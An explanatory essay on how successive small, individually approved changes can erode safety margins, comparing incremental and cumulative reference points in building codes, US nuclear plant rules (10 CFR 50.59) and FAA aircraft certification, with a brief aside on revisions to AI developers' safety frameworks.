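# Cumulative small changes and the erosion of safety margins under change control

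## How acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one

Nuclear power plants, airliners and many medical devices enter service only after a regulator has examined and accepted the design, but they change afterwards. The owner of a nuclear plant, for example, replaces parts that nobody makes any more, installs better instruments, raises the power output and adapts the plant to new rules. Change control is the set of rules for deciding which changes to an approved system may go ahead without new approval.

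Sending every change to the regulator would be unworkable. Since 1962, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let plant operators make certain changes on their own authority under 10 CFR 50.59. For decades the test was whether a change might increase the probability of an accident at all. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC notice that relaxed this test, concluded that a strict reading had burdened the industry "with no clear safety benefits". There is also a safety argument for flexibility. Operators use modifications to improve their plants based on experience, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety of Modifications at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) points out, so holding up every change would also delay repairs.

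Requiring no approval for changes would be worse, since the owner could abandon the approved design the next day. Regulators therefore sort changes by their importance. *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2022 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reserves the most thorough assessment, and possibly the regulator's prior approval, for changes that could significantly affect safety or that alter the principles behind the original licence. Changes with a minor influence get a lighter review.

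This kind of sorting treats each change separately and is designed to give small changes less scrutiny. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that large modifications generally cause fewer problems because they attract attention and resources, while people more easily overlook the safety significance of minor ones. That finding concerns single changes whose importance somebody missed. A series of changes is a harder case when each one really was as small as its assessor thought.

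### A unit on a roof

Suppose a steel beam supports a 500-pound air-conditioning unit on a flat roof and could carry more. That spare capacity is its safety margin, the distance between how a system is expected to perform and the limit beyond which it no longer counts as safe. The International Existing Building Code, a model code used in the United States, allows the beam to stay as it is if an alteration raises the design load by no more than 5%. In *The Basics of the 5% Rule*, the structural engineer Kirk Wagner explains that a new 525-pound unit needs no further analysis, but a 550-pound unit requires someone to check the beam against the current code for new buildings. Wagner grants that it would be unreasonable to call in an engineer for every minor job, especially when the original drawings are missing.

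Suppose the owner replaces the unit twice, ten years apart, first with a 525-pound unit and then with a 551-pound one. The second replacement adds just under 5% to the load on the roof at that time. But the load is then 10% above the original, and a single increase of that size would have failed the test. The two results differ because they use different reference points. A reference point is the state of the system with which a proposed change is compared. Incremental comparison compares a change with the state immediately before it. Cumulative comparison compares the state after the change with an earlier reference point, so it includes the combined effect of all changes since then.

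Wagner treats a second use of the 5% rule on the same beam as a violation, but the wording of the code is less clear. The City of Santa Ana's *Alterations—Level 2* reproduces the relevant section of the 2021 edition. The 5% clause covers the increase that "an alteration causes" and sets no starting date. The next clause allows the ratio of load to strength to rise by up to 10% for lateral loads, such as those from wind and earthquakes, but the calculation has to include the cumulative effects of all additions and alterations "since original construction". Because the 5% clause has no such reference point, a contractor who measures 5% from today's roof at least has an argument.

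A full review is an examination of the whole system, or of all its accumulated changes, by someone with authority to refuse it. For the roof, that would be an engineer who recalculates the beam under its total load and can insist on a stronger one. A reset moves the reference point forward, so that earlier changes no longer count. If the engineer accepts the beam with 551 pounds on it, a reset is reasonable, and later changes can be counted from 551. A reset can also happen without a review, because the next person measures from whatever is there. Incremental comparison amounts to cumulative comparison with a reset after every change.

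### The arithmetic

Suppose a rule lets a change go ahead without approval as long as it removes no more than 4% of the current margin. Call the original margin 100. The first change may leave 96, the second 96% of that, or 92.16, and after *n* changes the margin is

100 × 0.96ⁿ.

Ten changes that each comply with the rule leave about 66% of the original margin, and seventeen leave just under half. A single proposal to give up the third of the margin lost over those ten changes would have been more than eight times the permitted size and would have gone to the regulator.

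How quickly the margin shrinks depends largely on what the percentage is measured against. In this example the permitted step shrinks along with the margin, so the margin never quite runs out, and fifty changes still leave 13. The NRC's allowance for calculated radiation doses, 10% of the remaining margin, works the same way. If each change could instead remove 4% of the *original* margin, ten changes would leave 60 and twenty-five would leave nothing. The roof rule is riskier still when someone applies it incrementally, because its 5% is a share of the load, which grows with each change. If a beam can safely carry 20% more than its original load, three successive increases of 5% bring the load to about 116% of the original, and a fourth brings it to nearly 122%, which is over the beam's limit.

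These worst cases assume that every change uses its whole allowance and that none restores any margin, though many modifications are meant to make a plant safer. A margin of 66 is also not necessarily too small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 1999 that a nuclear plant has margins on many levels, including cautious assumptions in computer models, allowances for instrument drift, duplicate equipment, and regulatory limits that already leave room for uncertainty. It did not consider every one of them important enough to need its approval before an operator reduced it. The calculation shows only that limiting the size of each change does not limit the total reduction, so a margin that someone with authority accepted at 100 can fall to 66 without anyone deciding that 66 is enough.

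Cumulative comparison, which measures each change from the original design, closes this gap but requires more approvals. If the threshold stays at 4%, the second 4% change already needs approval, because the two together remove 7.84% of the margin. Once the allowance is used up, every later change that removes any margin needs approval, however trivial, until a full review resets the count. This nearly restores the unworkable system that change control was meant to avoid. A cumulative rule therefore needs either a larger threshold than an incremental one or regular resets, and both give up some of the protection.

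### Three ways in which changes combine

Acceptable changes add up most simply when each one increases the same quantity, such as the weight on a roof, the calculated dose or the number of people in a building. The remedy, keeping a running total, is at least easy to describe.

However, a running total covers only the quantity it tracks, so it can miss other effects of even a single change. In Wagner's example, workers move a 500-pound unit from a quarter of the way along a roof beam to the middle. The weight on the roof stays the same, but the bending load on the beam rises by a third. Several changes can also interact, so that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Typically, one change weakens or removes a backup that another relied on.

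In a hypothetical plant, either of two pumps can provide enough cooling, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. An engineer proposes servicing pump A less often, which raises its chance of failure to 5%, and argues that this is tolerable because pump B is there. The chance of losing both rises to 5 in 10,000. A colleague then proposes the same change for pump B, because pump A is there. Each change alone adds 4 in 10,000 to the original risk, so adding the two effects gives an expected risk of 9 in 10,000. The actual risk is 25 in 10,000, because each engineer's assessment was correct only while the other pump still had a 1% chance of failure.

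A cumulative comparison therefore has to cover the system with all the changes in place, not just the sum of the effects recorded on separate forms. The IAEA asks for something close to this: assessors should review how a significant modification might interact with other design changes, and should take account of any temporary modifications still in force. Doing so thoroughly is laborious, because twenty changes make 190 pairs, even before combinations of three are considered. Industrial examples are often untidy as well. *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an acrylic acid tank where operators had not resumed recirculation to the top and there was no temperature indicator, so the first sign of a runaway reaction was escaping vapour.

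The remaining way is less visible. Changes can make the written description of a system inaccurate, and every later assessment that relies on it will start from the wrong place. In the pump example, the second engineer could have found the right answer by looking up pump A's current failure rate. If the plant's documents still gave 1%, the second calculation would have made the change look as harmless as the first did. Incremental comparison is weakest here, because it can be a good method for catching interactions only if the "state immediately before" is the real one.

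The main description of a nuclear plant is its safety analysis report, which also includes the analyses showing that the plant is safe. Operators update the report as the plant changes. The NRC uses the term "de facto" changes for differences between the plant and this report that nobody evaluated. Such changes can be unintentional. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that maintenance workers may fit a part of a different design or material without anyone recognising that the repair has altered what the equipment does.

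Some changes involve no decision. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015), a paper from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, uses that term for an accumulation of small changes that often go unnoticed and that, because they are gradual, never prompt a risk assessment. One of its photographs from the offshore oil and gas industry shows a nozzle meant to spray water over a pressure vessel in a fire. During maintenance, someone put up a scaffolding pole directly in front of it. The drawings presumably still showed the vessel as protected. Because nobody proposes such changes, change control cannot catch them by comparing proposals with a reference point, and somebody has to inspect the site to find them.

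### Four answers

Regulated industries have tried four main answers to the problem, sometimes in combination.

- Judge each change alone, against the system as it now stands, which is broadly how the NRC's rule works for nuclear plants.
- Add up the changes since the last full review, an approach related to the FAA's *Advisory Material for the Establishment of the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical* (2001), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that individually modest updates to an aircraft can together equal a significant redesign.
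- Measure from a fixed reference design that does not move, as the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-480503* does on a small scale by applying earthquake requirements to certain older masonry buildings once alterations have raised the occupant load more than 20% above the original.
- Re-examine the whole system at intervals, whatever has or has not changed, as in the periodic safety reviews that some countries use, according to a draft guide from the IAEA, to assess the cumulative effects of ageing and modification at nuclear plants.

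The same choice of reference point arises for AI safety frameworks, which developers adopt without a regulator's approval. These are published policies on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Developers revise them, and a series of revisions that each look modest compared with the previous version may still end far from the original commitment.

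## Judging each change alone: nuclear plants

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of an American nuclear plant compares each proposed change with the plant as it now stands. The NRC deliberately chose this comparison when it rewrote the rule in 1999, despite the risk that small changes could add up. It also kept some limits that operators can't change without approval.

### Why the NRC relaxed its test

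Under the old test, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", and the word "may" caused difficulty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in its 1998 proposal for the new rule that an operator who was unsure whether a probability had gone up had to assume that it had. Operators therefore had to prove that an increase was impossible, even when nobody had a reason to expect one.

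*Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07, 2000), a draft manual from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes the problem from the operators' side. Operators applied for licence amendments, the formal route to approval, for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant. Some withdrew beneficial changes because of the work an amendment would take. If that happened often, the strict test harmed safety as well as costing money. However, the Institute had an interest in a looser rule, and its account gives no figures.

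The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its own argument on how it had licensed the plants. Its reviewers had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen once in a plant's life and those unlikely to happen at all. They generally assumed that a piece of equipment would fail and checked that the plant could cope, without estimating how often it would fail. The NRC reasoned in its 1999 notice that a small increase in probability would not have changed their decisions. The dose calculations also included a margin, because they typically used worst-case values for temperatures, flows and instrument errors and assumed the worst single failure of active equipment. The dose limits themselves were conservative too.

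The best argument for incremental comparison is that these limits still apply to the total. When an operator calculates an accident dose after the tenth change, the calculation covers all ten changes, and the result must still be below the regulatory limit. Small changes can therefore use up the space below the limit, but they cannot take the plant past it without approval. The plant must also keep meeting the engineering codes its operator has committed to. Any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, needs approval, however small it is.

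There is also a practical argument against comparing a change only with the original design, because the plant has changed since then. In the two-pump example, the second engineer needed pump A's current failure rate, not the original one. The NRC wanted operators to decide with "the most complete and accurate information", which usually means information about the current plant.

### Eight criteria and a moving reference point

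Under the 1999 text, an operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

- (i) cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report already covers;
- (ii) cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
- (iii) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident;
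- (iv) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction;
- (v) create the possibility of a new type of accident;
- (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result;
- (vii) exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- (viii) depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design or safety analyses.

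"Consequences" here means radiation doses to the public or to people at the plant. An operator planning a change in 2026 must use the current Code of Federal Regulations, whose wording may differ from the 1999 text.

A change that meets even one criterion triggers a review, but this does not mean that the change is dangerous. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells operators to establish first, through ordinary engineering work, that a change is safe, and only then to use the criteria to determine whether the NRC must approve it.

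All eight refer to the safety analysis report "as updated". Up to two years can pass between updates, so changes that the operator has made since the last one also count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for its inspectors, states that consulting the last submitted report is not enough. For research reactors and other facilities that do not have to submit updates, the 1999 notice states that operators judge a change against the existing facility, not the one that the NRC originally licensed.

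So the reference point resets after every change, whether or not the NRC has reviewed that change. Earlier changes are included in each new assessment as part of the existing plant, but they don't count against the allowance for the new change.

### Forty rem in one step or two

The NRC gave its most exact definition of "minimal" for radiation doses, which it measures in rem. Let *D* be the dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident and *L* the regulatory limit. Let *G* be the guideline for that accident in the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff use when they review a plant. An increase is minimal if it meets both of these conditions:

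increase ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *D*)

*D* + increase ≤ *G*

For accidents that it considers more likely, the NRC set *G* well below *L*.

In one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's examples, an accident during the handling of nuclear fuel would give a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area a calculated thyroid dose of 25 rem. The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. A proposed change would raise the dose to 65 rem, which is still under the guideline. But the operator needs approval because the increase of 40 rem is more than 10% of the gap between the original dose and the limit, which is 27.5 rem.

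Now suppose the same 40 rem comes from two changes of 20 rem each. The first raises the dose from 25 to 45 rem and passes, because 20 is less than the allowance of 27.5. The second starts from 45, where the gap is 255 rem and the allowance is 25.5, so the increase to 65 also passes. The dose ends up where the single change would have taken it, but the NRC has approved neither change. Rules on interdependent changes may prevent an operator from dividing one project like this, but two unrelated modifications a few years apart would both pass the dose test.

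The guideline limits how far this can go. The largest permitted first step raises the dose from 25 to 52.5 rem. The percentage rule alone would allow a second increase of 24.75 rem, but that would take the dose past 75 rem, where the operator has to stop. In this example, unreviewed changes can therefore use up 50 of the original 275 rem of margin, or about 18%, apart from a small tolerance for calculation error.

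Without the guideline, each maximal step would leave 90% of the remaining gap, and *n* steps would leave 0.9ⁿ of it. Starting again from 25 rem:

| Maximal steps | Calculated dose (rem) | Gap to the limit (rem) | Share of original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 275 | 100% |
| 1 | 52.5 | 247.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 77.3 | 222.8 | 81% |
| 7 | 168.5 | 131.5 | 48% |
| 20 | 266.6 | 33.4 | 12% |

Seven steps use up more than half of the gap. A single change as large as all seven combined would be more than five times the permitted increase.

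The table has some basis in practice, because the guideline is sometimes no stricter than the regulatory limit. When a steam generator tube ruptures, radioactive water from the reactor can escape into the steam system. The guideline for that accident is usually 10% of the limit. But reviewers also consider a version in which the water already contains a spike of radioactive iodine. The guideline for that version is the full limit, so only the percentage allowed for each change slows the drift.

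The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had considered other definitions of a minimal increase. One was a fixed 0.5 rem per change. In the fuel-handling example, an operator would have needed 275 such changes to use up half the gap, compared with seven if each change used 10% of the remaining gap. Another option was graduated. The proposal's figures imply increases of 30 rem while the dose was below half the limit, then 15, then 3 as it neared the limit. A long enough series of these increases could have reached the limit, although the NRC listed the possibility that several minimal increases might approach it among the factors behind the graduated figures. Most commenters preferred 10% of the remaining gap.

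The NRC treats differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error. In its example, a plant whose calculated dose is already 77 rem, above the guideline of 75, may go to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2. The example does not show whether the operator may later start again from 77.1, though this hardly matters for a limit of 300 rem.

It matters more in the control room, where the limit is 5 rem. If the calculated dose there is 4 rem, the percentage test allows an increase of 0.1 rem, so a rise to 4.5, an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fails. Ten successive increases, each the largest the test allows, would leave about a third of the original 1 rem margin. But the NRC told its inspectors in 2001 that increases of around 0.1 rem need no approval even if they fail the other conditions. Taken literally and applied to each change separately, this allowance would let the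 dose climb from 4 to 5 rem in ten equal steps. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft reserves the allowance for plants already above a guideline, which seems the more sensible reading.

If every dose below the limit were equally acceptable, the NRC would have had no reason to stop a single step of 40 rem while allowing two steps of 20. Some commenters wanted the limit alone to decide. The NRC refused because it wanted a chance to confirm the operator's analysis before a change went ahead. This partly justifies the different treatment, because a modification that adds 40 rem at once is probably a bigger engineering job, with more room for a serious mistake, than either of two that add 20.

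However, the gap below the limit also protects the public if an earlier analysis was wrong, and both routes leave the same small gap. If the gap exists partly to provide that protection, its total reduction matters, and the dose test does not measure that total.

Incremental comparison can also be the stricter method. Suppose an operator improves a filter and the calculated dose falls from 50 rem to 25, and a later change would raise it to 55. That is a minimal increase of 5 rem from the original 50, but an increase of 30 rem from 25, which exceeds the allowance of 27.5 and needs approval. Some commenters complained to the NRC that an operator who makes a plant safer gets no credit for it when the next change is evaluated.

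### Increases too small to notice

Doses are expressed in numbers, but the NRC did not require operators to calculate the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. For these, an operator can usually rely on engineering judgement. An increase in accident frequency exceeds the "minimal" standard only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. The NRC also accepted existing industry guidance that an operator may treat an increase as zero when it is too small or too uncertain to show that anything has really changed.

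This is sensible for a single change, and it removes the old burden of proving a negative. But suppose that twenty changes each raise the frequency of an accident by 2%, and that nobody can reliably detect an increase below 10%. Each assessor correctly reports no discernible increase, so a running total of the reported increases would stay at zero. Together, the changes raise the frequency by nearly 50%.

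Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft, operators who calculate the likelihood of a malfunction need approval for a change that more than doubles it. Unlike the dose allowance, this one does not shrink. Three successive doublings would multiply the original likelihood by eight, yet each could go ahead without approval if the operator compared it only with the likelihood just before that change.

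In the two-pump example, doubling each pump's original chance of failure would quadruple the chance of losing both. A wider check in the draft might catch this. Doubling a whole emergency system's likelihood of failure, it warns, would probably raise the frequency of the related accident by more than 10%, and so fail criterion (i). The draft also treats any loss of redundancy or independence as more than minimal. But an engineer who thinks of the job as a change to one pump would have to notice that the wider check applies.

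Some commenters asked the NRC to adopt numerical thresholds from Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on using risk estimates to decide on licence changes. The NRC answered that this would require a more fundamental revision of the rule.

### Limits that stay where they are

Criteria (vii) and (viii) limit these allowances. They replaced an older criterion that required approval whenever a change reduced the "margin of safety", a phrase the rule had never defined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they were meant to keep the relaxed criteria from letting a plant approach the minimum level of adequate protection without review.

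Criterion (vii) covers the physical barriers between the radioactive fuel and the outside world. In a power reactor, these are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. Each barrier has design limits that the NRC accepted during licensing, such as the pressure the containment must withstand. These limits are normally set far enough from the point of failure to give confidence that the barrier will hold. The criterion has no "minimal" allowance for exceeding a limit. Even moving a limit in the safer direction needs approval, because the NRC regards this as fundamentally altering the design.

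A limit of this kind applies equally to one large step and several small ones. Suppose the containment's limit is 60 pounds per square inch and the calculated pressure in an accident is 45. An operator may raise the calculated pressure to 59 without approval, in one change or in ten, provided no other criterion applies. Raising it to 61 needs approval even if the increase is split into small changes.

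But in the same example, the criterion allows 14 of the 15 pounds of margin to be lost without review. The NRC stated that a change which neither exceeds nor alters a barrier's limit "does not involve any reduction in the margin of safety". That is true of the margin between the limit and the point of failure, but such a change can greatly reduce the margin between the plant's expected performance and the limit.

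The notice illustrates this with a plant's auxiliary feedwater system, which pumps water to the steam generators after certain accidents so they can keep removing heat from the reactor. The safety analysis report gives the flow as 700 gallons per minute, but tests show that the pumps can deliver only 500. The operator repeats the safety analyses with the same method and finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits. It then leaves the pumps as they are and changes the figure in the report to 500.

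This change needs no approval under criterion (vii), although the flow has fallen by 29%. The operator could even install new pumps with the lower capacity. The NRC protects the limits on the fuel, the coolant system and the containment, but the operator may use up the spare pumping capacity.

The report then lists 500 gallons per minute, and the next engineer will start from that figure. If the flow later drops to 480, the operator has to run the analyses again, and they may show that a barrier would exceed its limit. The limit therefore stops the decline eventually, but until then a reader of the current report would see no sign that the system once delivered 200 gallons per minute more.

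An earlier NRC staff draft might have required approval for the feedwater change, because it covered any unfavourable change to the inputs of an analysis that supported a technical specification. All the commissioners rejected this requirement. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, objected that it would treat a wide range of ordinary values almost as if they were part of the licence, and would in effect prohibit the minimal increases that other criteria allowed. In February 1999 the staff suggested protecting the design capability of each system instead, but the NRC found it too difficult to identify that capability for every system in a plant.

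Criterion (viii) exists because fixed limits are of little use if an operator can change how performance against them is calculated. The NRC described how an operator could get around the rule in two steps. The operator first adopts a more favourable analysis and writes it into the safety analysis report, without changing the plant, and later uses that analysis to justify a physical change that would have failed under the old method.

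In one of the NRC's examples, an engineer calculating the stress an earthquake puts on a pipe assumes a certain amount of damping, meaning how quickly the shaking dies away. The report gives a value of 0.5%. Raising it to 2% lowers the calculated stress without altering the pipe, so the operator needs approval. An operator also needs approval to stop allowing for certain instrument errors, since that too makes the results look better.

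The control on methods leaves two ways in which margins could shrink. An operator may change part of a method without approval if the results are "essentially the same", which can include a slight shift in the favourable direction. Several such shifts could in principle add up, because the comparison is with the method in the current report. The NRC limited this by requiring that the difference play no part in deciding whether the plant meets a limit. An operator may also switch to a different method that the NRC has already approved for that purpose. If the new method gives more favourable results, later changes can use the extra margin. The NRC has at least reviewed such a method, although perhaps not for that particular plant.

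### The cumulative report that the NRC dropped

When the NRC proposed the rule in 1998, it warned that too high a threshold for review could erode safety margins, "particularly from the cumulative effect of more than one change". It concluded that allowing minimal increases would make it more important for operators to keep their safety analysis reports accurate and to take earlier changes into account. The NRC also wanted enough information to track the cumulative effect of changes.

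Jackson went further and proposed a cumulative test for discussion. An operator would have needed approval if a change, "or the net effect of multiple changes", reduced the margin of safety compared with the results the NRC had relied on when it licensed the plant. Two steps of 20 rem would have been no easier to make than one of 40, because any net movement towards the limit would have required approval. The test would also have brought back much of the burden the NRC was trying to remove.

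The Nuclear Regulatory Commission included a standard of no reduction among its published options, and no commenter supported it. The lack of support is weak evidence against the idea, because most of the commenters were companies that would have had to comply. Of the 60 submissions, 35 came from utilities with power reactors, and 40 commenters endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute.

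The NRC's main proposal on cumulative effects was milder. With each update of the safety analysis report, operators would have had to describe the net effect of all changes since the previous update on probabilities, doses and equipment performance. No total would have triggered a review. Anyone interested in the drift since licensing could have traced it, but only by combining a long series of these reports.

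Many commenters called the requirement burdensome and unnecessary. Some pointed out that they would have to quantify increases in probability that they had judged only qualitatively. The complaint about the extra work was fair, but without those numbers nobody could know the total increase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that the burden was not justified, given the criteria it had adopted and the existing duty to update the report, and it dropped the requirement. It estimated the paperwork at 3,100 hours per response under the proposal and 2,900 under the final rule. The 200-hour difference reflects all the changes between the two versions, so the cumulative report probably accounted for only part of it.

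The guidance that followed kept the incremental comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft of February 2000 measures a dose increase from "the most up-to-date analyses of record" and repeats the NRC's example of the 40-rem step. In some places it calls for a wider view. For instance, when a manual action by an operator replaces an automatic one, the evaluator has to consider aggregate effects such as the workload at that moment. The NRC endorsed a later version, dated November 2000. Its 2001 guide for inspectors requires operators to review each change separately, unless it is interdependent with another, and to take account of the changes already made.

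Operators already produce records that could support a cumulative assessment. At least every 24 months, they must send the NRC a brief description of each change they evaluated against the eight criteria, with a summary of the evaluation. They must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. The reports can omit changes that an operator screened out at the start because they had no adverse effect on how the plant is meant to work. An NRC engineer could compare successive versions of a plant's safety analysis report and recalculate the totals to see how far the plant had moved since licensing, but 10 CFR 50.59 does not require anyone to do so.

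## Adding up changes since the last upgrade: aircraft

An American manufacturer that proposes to make an airliner heavier may also have to count the weight it added in earlier versions. This requirement comes from 14 CFR 21.101, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, and is close to the cumulative test that the NRC considered for nuclear plants and dropped. The FAA rule determines which edition of the safety rules a major design change must meet, whereas 10 CFR 50.59 determines whether a change needs approval. A major change to an aircraft design always needs the FAA's approval.

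The edition of the rules matters because the FAA keeps amending them. Each approved design has a type certificate and a certification basis, which is the set of airworthiness rules the design must meet, each as amended on a stated date. A completely new aircraft must meet the current rules, but before 2000 a modified one could usually stay with the rules in its existing certificate, however old they were.

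### Why the FAA began to count

Until the early 1940s, even fitting a different engine meant applying for a new type certificate under the rules then in force. This was not a great burden, because the rules changed slowly. Once technology and regulation began changing faster, the FAA's predecessor began to require a new certificate only for very extensive changes.

Manufacturers came to rely on this. In its Federal Register notice of the new rule (2000), the FAA described a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more derivatives of existing ones, some of which stayed in production for decades. The Boeing 737 MAX, a later example, came from a long line of derivatives. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explained that the rule was introduced because "incremental design approval changes accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

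A derivative aircraft could satisfy every rule in its certificate and still fall further behind the standards for new aircraft each time the FAA tightened them. This differs somewhat from the loss in the nuclear examples, where a calculated dose rose gradually towards a limit. The FAA did not claim that such derivatives were unsafe, and noted that in practice they had features addressing the intent of most current standards. But it argued that a product changed in small steps until it was essentially new should be about as safe as a comparable product designed from scratch.

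The rule also moved the burden of proof to the applicant. Previously, the FAA had to show that the old rules were inadequate for a proposed change. Since then, the latest rules have applied by default to most aircraft, and an applicant who wants to use older ones has to justify an exception.

### What makes a change significant

The most important exception covers changes that the FAA finds "not significant". The rule requires the FAA to consider each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". The FAA's guidance, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (AC 21.101-1B, 2016), explains that the relevant changes are those whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust or weight, or sections added to the fuselage.

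A change is automatically significant if it meets any one of three criteria:

- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration, for example because a conventional tail becomes a T-tail.
- It does not keep its principles of construction, for example because composites replace metal in the main structure.
- The assumptions used for its certification no longer hold, for example because the manufacturer pressurises a cabin that was designed without pressurisation.

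The applicant proposes a classification and the FAA decides, based on the effect on the whole aircraft. Most of this is engineering judgement, but a few of the FAA's examples include numbers. On a small airplane, raising the maximum difference between cabin and outside pressure by more than 10% is normally significant. Two successive 6% increases would each fall below that threshold if the FAA looked at them separately, but together they come to just over 12%, so the second would be significant.

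The third criterion has caused the most trouble. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), an advisory committee drawn largely from industry found the current definition of "assumptions" difficult to apply consistently. It also noted a perception that people used the definition as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. The committee proposed a narrower definition but kept the duty to account for all previous relevant changes.

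If a change is significant, the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. These areas can include parts that nobody has altered. For instance, adding a fuel tank can bring the entire fuel system under those rules because fuel now moves through it differently.

Even then, the applicant can keep an older rule if complying with the latest one would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical, meaning that the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. In one of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer adds winglets, which requires a few new fasteners in the wing fuel tanks. Their sealed caps give more lightning protection than the old rule required, but less than the latest rule requires. The manufacturer may argue that full compliance would add little to safety.

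This kind of exception depends on the sealed caps staying in place, so the FAA's committee wants such features recorded in the certification basis as conditions. If a later modification or repair removed the extra protection, the exception would lapse.

A change that is not significant can normally be approved under the aircraft's existing certification basis, provided those rules are adequate for it. For example, if an owner fits a flight-critical electronic air data display and the aircraft's existing rules do not cover lightning and strong radio fields, the FAA applies the later rules on both, even though the change is not significant.

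FAA staff examined 227 past projects for the Federal Register notice to estimate how often the new rule would matter. They judged that about 49% involved no significant change and another 10% would qualify for one of the other exceptions. Later rules would have applied to the remaining 41%, in most cases adding less than 10% to the cost of compliance. These figures were a forecast based on staff judgement, made before anyone had worked under the rule.

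### How a 5% increase becomes 12%

In an example from the FAA's guidance, an applicant proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%. Earlier increases of 4% and 3% went ahead without an upgrade to the certification basis, so the applicant must present the proposal as an increase of about 12%.

The FAA simply adds the percentages. If each one refers to the weight at the time, the total is slightly higher. For an aircraft that originally weighed 80,000 pounds:

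| Change | New weight (pounds) | Increase over previous version | Increase since last upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83,200 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Second | 85,696 | 3% | 7.1% |
| Third (proposed) | 89,981 | 5% | 12.5% |

The FAA would consider an extra 4,285 pounds under incremental comparison, but its actual rule has it consider the total of 9,981. The example does not include a decision on whether the 12% increase is significant. A larger total makes a finding of significance more likely but does not guarantee it, since the FAA still has to judge how the extra weight affects the aircraft.

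If the FAA finds the change significant and the manufacturer brings the affected areas up to the latest rules, the count restarts, and a further 5% increase would count as 5%. A manufacturer can also restart the count by choosing the latest rules from the outset, and then nobody has to decide whether the change is significant.

This kind of reset is much easier to defend than the automatic one in the nuclear rule, because the manufacturer must first show that the affected parts of the heavier aircraft meet current standards.

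Even if the count resets at each upgrade, a design can still change a lot over time. Three rounds of 12% growth, each followed by an upgrade, would leave the aircraft about 40% heavier than the original, although no single count had exceeded 12%. Growth on roughly this scale has occurred in Airbus's single-aisle aircraft, whose weight and thrust rose by approximately 30% with no airframe or system change beyond a longer fuselage, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024). Whether this growth matters depends on how complete each upgrade is, and the exceptions allow upgrades to be incomplete.

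### One old rule on three aircraft

The guidance's other example deals with an incomplete upgrade. A type certificate covers three models: the original X-100, the X-200 derived from it, and the X-300 derived from the X-200. The manufacturer now wants to change the X-300.

While reviewing the X-300's certification basis, the applicant or the FAA discovers that the damage tolerance rule is still at the amendment that applied to the X-100. This rule concerns whether a structure can stay safe with a crack or other damage until inspectors find it. The FAA granted an exception for this rule when it approved the X-200, and the X-300 inherited the old version.

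The applicant must examine the cumulative effects of the changes that produced the X-200 and the X-300, not just the newly proposed change. It must consider those effects as far as they relate to the new proposal and to damage tolerance, and determine whether a later amendment of the rule should now apply.

Suppose the X-200 had a longer fuselage, the X-300 was heavier, and the latest proposal would add more weight. All three changes could increase the stress on the same fuselage panels. A comparison with the X-300 alone would include only the newest change, and a running total of weight would omit the longer fuselage. The review has to cover the combined effect of all three on the structure.

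The example also shows that the starting point for adding up changes can differ from one subject to another. If the X-200 met new rules on emergency exits, changes to the exits are counted from the X-200, while changes affecting damage tolerance are still counted from the X-100. An exception therefore postpones the question of whether a later amendment should apply until the next related change. Even then, the old rule may stay in place if the applicant concludes, and the FAA agrees, that the combined changes do not justify a later amendment.

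### Where the count stops

The test does not apply to minor changes, which the FAA approves by a separate route and automatically treats as not significant. The FAA's definition of previous relevant changes does not expressly exclude them, so a later major change could bring them into the total. But a long series of only minor changes would never prompt anyone to calculate the total.

The count also covers only the affected area. If a manufacturer fits new engines and can show that the passenger doors are unaffected, the doors can stay under their old rules, no matter how many times this happens. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority objected to this before the rule became final, arguing that a product should not be able to use outdated standards indefinitely merely because it was a changed product. It wanted the original design standard as the reference point, but the FAA chose the latest certification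 basis.

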